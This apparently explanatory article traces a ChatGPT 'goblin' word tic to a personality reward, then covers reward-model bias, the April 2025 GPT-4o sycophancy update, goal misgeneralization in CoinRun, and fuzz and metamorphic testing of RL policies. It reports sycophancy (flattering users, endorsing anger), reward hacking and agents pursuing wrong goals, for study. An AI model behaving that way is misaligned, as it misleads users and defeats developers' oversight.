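Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly across responses.

The ratio could have causes other than training. The prompt calls for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. But neither explains why mentions increased during training, so OpenAI examined the rewards.

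### Comparing outputs for the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. For each reward signal, the difference between the two average scores is the uplift. The table shows how this works with invented scores:

| Task | Nerdy reward: with, without | Uplift | Correctness reward: with, without | Uplift |
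| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain recursion | 0.8, 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Repair a database query | 0.7, 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Plan a trip | 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7, 0.6 | +0.1 |

Comparing outputs for the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story could produce both more goblins and higher playfulness scores, and the reward could then wrongly appear to be the cause of the goblins.

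In the real audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI did not report the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest count that fits the percentage is 16 of 21 datasets. If the reward had no bias for or against creatures and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

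The comparison leaves some doubt about what the reward favoured. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblin. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because both versions are the model's rewrites, they differ mainly in that feature. OpenAI reported no such test, which for ChatGPT would mean scoring an answer that mentions "a little goblin in your parser" against the same answer with "a small fault in your parser".

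### How a reward model learns a taste

OpenAI did not disclose whether the Nerdy reward came from a reward model trained on people's choices, like the one for cheerful text in 2019, or from a language model given grading instructions. A reward model can learn an unwanted preference from weak evidence.

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a score *s*, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

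P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied why chatbots overuse words like "nuanced" and "underscore". They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one of them trained on human preferences, to find words that the preference-trained version used more. They then showed people pairs of scientific abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few. Across 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words only slightly more often, 52.4% of the time.

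A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the two kinds of abstract ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096 apart. Even this small difference can have a large effect, because the policy is trained to raise the score, not to match how often people chose each kind. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one text over another by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in their scores. For *d* = 0.096, the odds rise 2.6-fold with β = 0.1 and about 120-fold with β = 0.02.

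"Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in text from the base version of Llama and 124.9 times in text from the trained version, a 29-fold increase. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions also differ in other parts of their training. Juzek and Ward chose abstracts that differed in many of the words at once, so the preference for any single word must be even weaker.

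A reward model can also exaggerate a preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. On pairs rewritten to differ mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, usually by scoring the answer with more jargon higher.

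### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures also became more common without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, mentions might have risen from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it.

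This would make sense if training had made "goblin" more likely in general. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to a rare token's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor, however rare the token was. Every personality uses the same weights, so some spillover is unsurprising.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads. They trained small open models to imitate answers containing the word "goblin", using a single system prompt each time, and then tested them with other prompts as well. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. After training with a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which sounds much closer to Nerdy, the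 difference between the training prompt and other prompts was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit appeared mostly with the training prompt.

They explain the difference by how closely a prompt resembles the model's default personality, and they measured this resemblance from the model's internal activations. The habit tended to spread more when the training prompt was closer to the default (the average correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

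The 78-fold ratio in ChatGPT also indicates that the habit mostly stayed in one place, but even a small spread can be noticeable when people normally see almost no goblins. The experiment differs from what happened at OpenAI because Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit by imitation, without a reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the reward, in which an agent received 0.02 points for every message it sent in one phase of a game. The agent learned to send duplicate messages, and similar behaviour spread to actions that earned no points.

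### Goblins in the training data

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often use one model's outputs as examples for the supervised fine-tuning of its successor. If a reward favours playful answers and some of these mention goblins, the examples will mention goblins too. A model that imitates them will mention goblins more often, and its outputs can end up in the next set of examples, so the habit can continue after developers remove the reward.

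OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found other creature words that the model used as tics, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

An inherited habit may also make the effects of later training spread further to other prompts. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, then received the same training with one. The average gap between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8.

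OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the data. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone identified the Nerdy reward, so it may also have learned from the reward directly.

### Four repairs

After finding the missing minus sign in 2019, OpenAI could correct the code and retrain one model. Here it made several repairs, each of which left part of the problem in place:

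| Repair | What it changed | What it left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The prompt that users' conversations ran with | The weights of GPT-5.4 |
| Removing the reward | The training of later models | Models that had already learned from it |
| Filtering creature words from the training data | The examples that later models imitate | Similar habits in other words |
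| Adding an instruction to Codex | The answers of GPT-5.5 in Codex | The weights of GPT-5.5 |

Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but this doesn't show that the reward had caused them. If former Nerdy users then got answers with as few goblins as everyone else's, mentions would fall by about 66% even with no change to the model's weights.

The fourth repair, an instruction to the model, became public before OpenAI had explained the problem. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub with the code for Codex. OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Willison (2026) copied this wording to his blog on 28 April. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, along with a command that starts Codex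 without the instruction.

An instruction like this is quick to add and needs no retraining, but it may only partly suppress a learned habit. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When they told it to refuse in a system prompt, it still accepted 26.2% of them. The original model accepted none with the same prompt.

Removing a reward also removes whatever it did well. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained their reward models further on pairs of answers in which the one with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. Disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a general test of reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar method that first looks for unwanted preferences automatically. Either approach might have produced a Nerdy reward that gave high scores for playfulness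 but not for creatures.

Another option is to allow the habit in Nerdy but keep it out of everything else. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty during training for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt. The share of Llama's answers containing goblins fell from 50.5% to 6.1% with other prompts and rose slightly, to 64.0%, with the training prompt.

### The missing experiment

OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with creatures and that such outputs became more common during training. The reward plausibly contributed to the increase, but other rewards or data could have too, especially outside the Nerdy personality. To measure the reward's share, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it, keeping everything else the same, and compare how often creatures appear.

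Nautiyal (2026) ran such an experiment on a small language model in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. He gave the model extra reward for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". In an early version of the experiment, he retrained the model without the rollouts that had received the extra reward. The frequency of that answer fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference.

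He also tried methods that need less compute, which compare the weight changes caused by each training step with those that would produce the behaviour. These methods found the right steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps only by the size of their weight changes, without reference to "QZXBT", did about as well.

A single retraining would not be enough, because the result can vary with the random seed. In the main version of Nautiyal's experiment, the trained model said "QZXBT" in response to 100%, 40% or 70% of the test prompts, depending on the seed. Repeating the full training of a model like GPT-5.4 would be very expensive just to explain a verbal tic, but OpenAI could repeat a shorter stage of training or use a smaller model.

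### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update that caused a more serious change in style. The update to GPT-4o, which reached all users by 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

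This can happen without an error in any of the rewards. In the invented example below, the main reward scores an honest answer higher, and user feedback scores a flattering one higher:

| | Main reward | User feedback | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 60:40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.72** |

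The best answer changes once user feedback makes up more than a third of the total. Testing each reward separately would not reveal this. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The update passed most of its checks before release. Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. But A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and this feedback was also the new reward. A model trained to get more thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release checks measured sycophancy.

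Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights is the closest equivalent to reverting a faulty edit in ordinary software. It was much less feasible for the goblin metaphors, which had built up over several models.

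OpenAI then announced changes to its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- The release checks include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

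Tests for sycophancy need a careful judge. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial language models choose between answers, the models picked the more sycophantic one about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI also promised users a choice of several default personalities. ChatGPT later offered this choice, and one option was Nerdy.

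The new process might not have stopped the goblins, since one goblin in one answer looks harmless to a tester. A better check would be to give the old and new models the same prompts, count every word in their answers, and list the words whose use has grown most. Nobody has to suspect a particular word in advance. Juzek and Ward ran this check on the two versions of Llama, though their list includes some probable flukes, such as "radar". The check could easily miss sycophancy, because a model can flatter people in ordinary words.

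## An agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can learn unwanted behaviour even from a reward that never favours it, unlike the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which tended to score answers with goblins higher. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

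Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles and went to the right-hand end, but it took the coin only if it happened to run into it. The paper's later version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), called this failure goal misgeneralization, which is now the usual name.

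### How often the agent gets the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The random program did this well because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead comes from avoiding obstacles. In one level, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

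In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and a different learning algorithm. They also tested the agents with an invisible coin. An agent that steers by the coin should do much worse when the coin is invisible, but these agents earned almost the same reward.

Varying the coin's position in a small share of training levels makes the failure much less common. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents, placing the coin randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At 2%, agents ran past the coin to the end about a third as often as before, and the failure became rarer as the share grew. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of every training level. Their agents learned to get the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one.

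### Two goals with the same score

A small example shows why the training score can't reveal the problem. Take a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts on square 2, and the episode ends when it takes the coin or after ten moves. Now compare two reward functions:

- The coin reward pays 1 point for reaching the coin.
- The end reward pays 1 point for reaching square 4 for the first time.

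In the training level, the coin is on square 4, so both functions give 1 point at the same moment whatever the agent does. Each policy therefore has the same return under either function. The learning algorithm receives only observations, actions and rewards, so if a developer swapped one function for the other and retrained with the same seed on the same machine, every update and the final policy would be the same.

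In the test level, the coin is on square 0. The best first move is left under the coin reward and right under the end reward. No single policy can be best for both, so training on the first level must give the wrong result for at least one of them. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the training data is the same whichever reward function the developer meant.

With γ = 0.99, the returns under the coin reward are:

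| Position of the coin | Policy that goes to the coin | Policy that goes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square 4 (training) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Square 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Square 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

The middle row explains much of the 59% in CoinRun. Moving the coin doesn't always separate the two goals, because an agent heading right may collect it anyway.

The same argument applies to 100,000 training levels if the coin is at the right-hand end of all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two objectives have the same best policies in every training setting but diverge strongly elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that follows the wrong one.

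These proofs establish what can happen, but not how likely it is. Koch and colleagues suspect that their agent learned to go right because that is a simpler rule for choosing actions than finding a coin. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, so colour mattered more than shape, though the reward had favoured neither. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from how an agent was trained, using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

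### Keeping the skill but not the goal

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it loses its skill. When Langosco and colleagues changed the image contrast, the CoinRun agent could no longer play properly. Such a failure is easy to notice, and the damage is usually limited to what an incompetent agent can do.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the test setting:

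- The model is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would make it do the task well.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal, one that also fitted its behaviour in training.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map.

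The first condition is the hardest to check because nobody can say exactly how much extra training counts as "a little". Shah and colleagues call this part of their definition provisional.

### A goal or a habit

Under this definition, a goal is only a description that fits what the agent does. Koch and colleagues similarly say that an agent has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. Neither definition requires the network to represent the goal internally.

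The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the CoinRun agent as ignoring the coin and going to the coin's original location. In most levels, "go to the coin's original location" and "keep moving right" predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so "keep moving right" is the better description.

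That sounds more like a habit than a goal. But PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them.

Koch and colleagues also tried to measure whether behavior reflects a goal or a habit. They compared two explanations of a path through a grid. Either an agent was heading for some square, or a device was reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the wrong square came from an agent, and 0.07 for mostly random paths. But the researchers had scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the results don't settle whether the CoinRun agent had a goal or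 a habit.

Some policies don't clearly pursue either the intended goal or a wrong one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that went to the cheese in some mazes and, in others, to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have learned both behaviours and to switch between them depending on the maze.

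The description most useful to a developer is the one that predicts the agent's next failure. An agent that heads for the end of a level would stop there, while one that keeps moving right might run off the edge of a platform beyond it.

### Are the levels part of the specification?

The CoinRun failure could be blamed on the designers rather than the agent, because training never showed the agent the difference it missed. On this view, the designers gave the agent an incomplete specification, and the fault is in the program that generates the levels. The failure would then be much like an ordinary bug, with a missing case and a short fix.

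The other view is that the specification was complete, since the reward function gives the right score in every level, including the test levels. The agent received only the function's output in the training levels. Shah and colleagues therefore call the feedback "underspecified" rather than incorrect, and distinguish this from reward misspecification. The circling boat in CoastRunners, an example of misspecification, scored well on its reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its reward once the coin moves.

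Sometimes the training data does contain the missing information. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Preferring shields had barely reduced its score in the short episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes didn't have the problem.

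It makes practical sense to count the levels as part of the specification, because developers can change them. But calling the specification "incomplete" explains little, because every set of training levels keeps some things fixed, and most of those things turn out not to matter.

### Finding the wrong goal

The most direct test is to list the goals that fit the training levels and build a level in which they lead to different behaviour. The moved coin, the permeable wall and the yellow star are all tests of this kind. The invisible coin is also useful because it shows whether a feature affects the behaviour at all. Thinking of the rival goals is difficult, but an automatic search for states in which the agent fails can help.

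Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent could recognize when it needed help. The agent handed control to an expert when its action probabilities showed that it was unsure. It collected more coins this way, but it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better.

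To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. When given the game's picture, the program called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. When given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. The agent's network may have learned to ignore the coin, but coins often lay on ledges, so the program may instead have learned that calling the expert near ledges worked well enough.

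Developers can read a policy if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, in a world where the goal and some lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy solved only that layout, and the agent got stuck when either moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck better fits Shah and colleagues' description of lost skill.

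### Training on the levels with the most to lose

Adding varied levels prevents the failure only if the goals lead to different behavior in enough of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few may not be enough in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose 1% of training episodes use the corridor with the coin on square 0. A policy that always goes right averages 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, and one that goes to the coin averages 0.99. Training may easily stop before closing this 0.01 gap.

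Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets there. The policy that always goes right has a regret of 0 in the original corridor and 0.99 in the second. A program that keeps picking the highest-regret levels will therefore train on the second corridor until the policy goes to the coin. They prove that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, it loses at most ε on average over any mixture of those levels.

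They tested this in three maze tasks, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. With levels drawn at random, agents learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the third, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not enough in every task. In a task where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest method, which also edited levels and was given the best possible return for each, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

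Developers rarely know the best possible return in a level, so they often estimate regret using the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. This makes regret look small in levels where the agent has never done well. In a task that involved collecting keys to open chests, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than drawing levels at random.

The method also needs a way to create levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without new rewards. Their program used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to generate two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained further on test levels with that reward and got the coin in 71.70% of new ones. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards, with no human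 choice, got it in 65.42%. The standard agent got it in 59.13%, but had not trained on levels with moved coins. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

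## Searching trained policies for failures, from CartPole to Go

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, but someone first had to think of moving it. When nobody knows what to look for, a program can run a trained policy from many starting states and record where it fails. This search finds the policy's own failures, whereas mutation testing measures how well tests detect planted faults.

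The first difficulty is choosing the starting states, because a well-trained policy succeeds from nearly all of them. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) measured a failure rate of about 0.5% for a publicly available LunarLander policy, or about one failure per 200 random landings.

The second difficulty is that a failure may be one that no policy could have prevented. Suppose a lander is 5 metres above the ground and falling at 12 m/s, and its engine can slow it by at most 10 m/s every second. It needs 12² / (2 × 10) = 7.2 metres to stop, so it will crash under any policy. A test oracle for a policy should separate such cases from failures that a better policy would have avoided.

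### Crashes and broken rules

The simplest oracle reports every crash or broken rule. *MDPFuzz* (Pang et al., 2021) used it to test policies for driving, aircraft collision avoidance, and walking. A car failed if it hit another vehicle or a building, and a two-legged robot failed if its head touched the ground.

They restricted the starting conditions so that every crash was avoidable. The tested car began at rest in traffic that would not run into it, so it could always avoid a crash by staying put. The robot's course had a flat stretch between any two obstacles.

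Without such restrictions, this oracle can produce many false alarms. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, started their LunarLander tests partway through a flight, after up to 25 partly random actions. They then used a search to check the states from which the policy crashed, and found that in at least half of them, no sequence of actions could have saved the lander.

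### Failing an easier version of a solved task

Eniser and colleagues wanted an oracle that recognises avoidable failures without knowing the best policy. Suppose a car gets safely past five vehicles, but crashes when a tester removes one and runs the test again. The crash was avoidable, because the decisions that worked in heavier traffic would have worked again. This is metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of related tests are consistent with each other instead of checking each result on its own.

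More exactly, state *t* is a relaxation of state *s* if, for every policy starting from *s*, some policy starting from *t* succeeds whenever the first one does. Let P(π, *s*) be the probability that policy π fails from *s*, and P*(*s*) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If π fails more often from the easier state, then

P(π, *t*) > P(π, *s*) ≥ P*(*s*) ≥ P*(*t*)

The first step is what the tester observed. The second holds because no policy does better than the best one, and the third because *t* is easier. Suppose a policy crashes in 10% of runs with five vehicles ahead and 30% with four. The best possible policy crashes in at most 10% of runs with four, so the tested policy has a fault.

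In practice, the tester has to estimate these probabilities. Eniser and colleagues ran the policy 50 times from each state and compared each state with up to 500 harder ones. With this many comparisons, chance alone can cause false alarms. If two states both have a true crash rate of 10%, and the easier one crashes the expected 5 times in 50 runs, the harder one has a 43% chance of crashing fewer than 5 times. Eniser and colleagues left a proper statistical test for future work.

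A faster method fixes the random seed, so that chance events are the same, and compares a single pair of runs. A bug found this way may be a sensible decision that happened to turn out badly with that seed. In LunarLander, however, Eniser and colleagues also found 98% of these bugs when they compared failure rates.

The researchers could check the method against a perfect oracle in Highway, a simple driving game they had written. The perfect oracle identified avoidable failures in an average of 588.7 of the tested states, and the metamorphic oracle reported them in 553.2. With fixed seeds, the figures were 79.8 and 71.2. A cruder rule, that the policy should choose the same action in both versions, found 40.3.

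The two versions have to be similar. Almost any policy can drive on an empty road, so removing all the traffic would reveal little. Eniser and colleagues removed one car, lowered the moon's surface a little, or made the robot's path slightly smoother.

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that can run this and other kinds of test on policies in common simulators. Gross and colleagues used it to test a CartPole policy, making starts easier by setting the pole closer to upright. They found over 100 bugs, in which the policy dropped the pole from the easier start despite having balanced it from the harder one.

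A smaller angle isn't always easier, though. A pole that leans left but is swinging right is on its way up. If the tester sets it upright without changing its speed, it immediately starts falling to the right. CartPole has no randomness after the start, so a failure from the upright position is still a bug if some policy could have balanced the pole from there. Such a policy probably exists when the angle and speed are small, but this is less certain near the limits of the game.

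Designing easier versions by hand takes some knowledge of each task. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) automated this step for classical planning problems, where a formal model describes the effect of every action. Their oracles found bugs much faster than existing search-based oracles.

A metamorphic oracle can also reveal a wrong goal. In the five-square corridor, the policy that always goes right reaches a coin two squares to its right but misses one that is one square to its left. A tester who knows that a closer coin is easier to reach would report a bug, even without suspecting that the policy always goes right. But if a policy fails both the hard version and the easy one, the comparison doesn't expose the bug.

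### A challenger trained on the policy's own runs

A robot that never falls but takes a slow route passes any crash test. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, built a system called Delta to find such inefficiencies too. Delta compares the policy with a second one, the challenger:

1. A search program tests the policy for crashes for two hours, and Delta records every run.
2. An offline learning algorithm, which uses recorded data and never acts in the environment, trains the challenger on these runs.
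3. A second search runs both policies from the same starts for two hours. Delta reports each start from which the challenger earns a higher return.

This is differential testing, as in the comparison of PPO libraries, but Delta creates the second version itself. The challenger can outdo the policy it learned from by combining the good parts of different recorded runs, such as the start of one and the end of another. It doesn't have to be better overall. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the challengers averaged −128.2 points, slightly above the policy's −129.8.

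Across five simulated tasks, Delta reported an average of 2,517.9 issues per task. In the basic experiments, none of the tasks has any randomness after the start, so every report is correct in the sense that the challenger's run proves a higher return was possible.

The reports don't show how much higher the score was, because He and colleagues counted any difference. MountainCar takes away 1 point per step, so reaching the hilltop one step sooner is enough to count. Two equally good policies would each beat the other from many starting states. Delta lets the user set a minimum difference, which would remove the trivial cases.

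In tasks with randomness, one policy can beat another once by luck. For a simulated one-legged robot in random wind, He and colleagues ran both policies five times from each start and reported an issue only if a statistical test gave *p* below 0.05. Delta found an average of 87.8 issues this way. With five runs per policy, the test wrongly flags almost 5% of the starts from which the two policies are equally good, so a search over thousands of starts will produce some false alarms.

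Delta also relies on a correct reward. If the racing agent finished its race and the challenger scored more points by circling the marker, Delta would report the agent that finished as faulty.

He and colleagues say that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the policy is close to the best possible. That seems too strong. The challenger learns only from what the policy did during the tests, so if the policy never tried a shortcut, the challenger has no data on where that shortcut leads.

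### Random, evolutionary and fuzzing search

Random testing picks each starting state independently. An evolutionary search tests a random group of starting states, keeps those with the lowest returns, and varies them to produce the next group. Fuzzing, which engineers also use to crash ordinary programs, makes small random changes to promising inputs.

MDPFuzz, the program by Pang and colleagues, works as follows:

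1. It tests random starts for two hours. For each one, it also tests a slightly changed copy and divides the difference in return by the size of the change. The result is the start's sensitivity.
2. It picks a start, favouring those with high sensitivity, and changes it slightly.
3. It runs the policy from the changed start and records any crash.
4. If there was no crash, it keeps the changed start for further use if the return fell or the run looked unfamiliar.

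Suppose a small nudge lowers the return from 100 to 98 at one start and from 100 to 60 at another. The sensitivities are in the ratio 2 to 40, so the program picks the second start about 95% of the time. The idea is that a policy whose return changes a lot after a small nudge is probably close to failing.

To judge whether a run is unfamiliar, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs covered the same states:

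density = p(*s*₀) × Π p(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / p(*s*ₜ)

Here p(*s*₀) measures how common the first state was, and each fraction measures how common the move from one state to the next was. A low density means the policy did something new.

Pang and colleagues reported that this novelty check helped the program find many more crashes. In 12 hours, the full program found an average of 161.7 crashes in one driving policy and 135.7 in the aircraft system. Without the check, it found far fewer in the driving policy, and in the aircraft system it found hardly any new ones after the first four hours.

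### Bugs in the bug finder

When Mazouni and colleagues tried to reproduce these results, they found ordinary programming mistakes in MDPFuzz. One was in the test of a game in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The program stored its starts in a pool, and the mistake amounts to the first of these lines, where the second was needed:

```python
pool.append(state)
pool.append(copy(state))
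```

The first line stores the state object itself, which keeps changing as the game runs. The pool therefore filled with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. Because of a second mistake, the program created the slightly changed copies but never used them. Correcting only the first mistake would have made every sensitivity zero.

With the mistakes corrected, the version without the novelty check found more failures in three of the four original tasks. Mazouni and colleagues then reimplemented the method from its published description and tested it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The simpler version found at least as many failures in every task, including 175% more in the aircraft system and 33% more in the driving task. Calculating the densities more than doubled the running time in six of the seven tasks.

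Both kinds of fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six tasks. The exception was LunarLander, where all three methods did about equally well. To find out why, Mazouni and colleagues ran the policy from 4 million evenly spaced starting points. The failures formed clusters, which should have favoured fuzzing, so the tie remains unexplained.

Such a map was possible because starts differed in only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of an initial push. A start in the driving task has 406 numbers. Trying even two values for each would take 2⁴⁰⁶ runs, so a search can sample only a tiny part of that space.

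In two tasks, random testing seemed to find a wider variety of failures than fuzzing, which concentrated on particular clusters. Random testing also gives an estimate of how often the policy fails. If 25 of 5,000 random starts lead to a crash, the failure rate is about 0.5% for starts chosen that way. The same count from a fuzzer gives no such estimate, because a fuzzer steers its search toward failures.

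### How many bugs are there?

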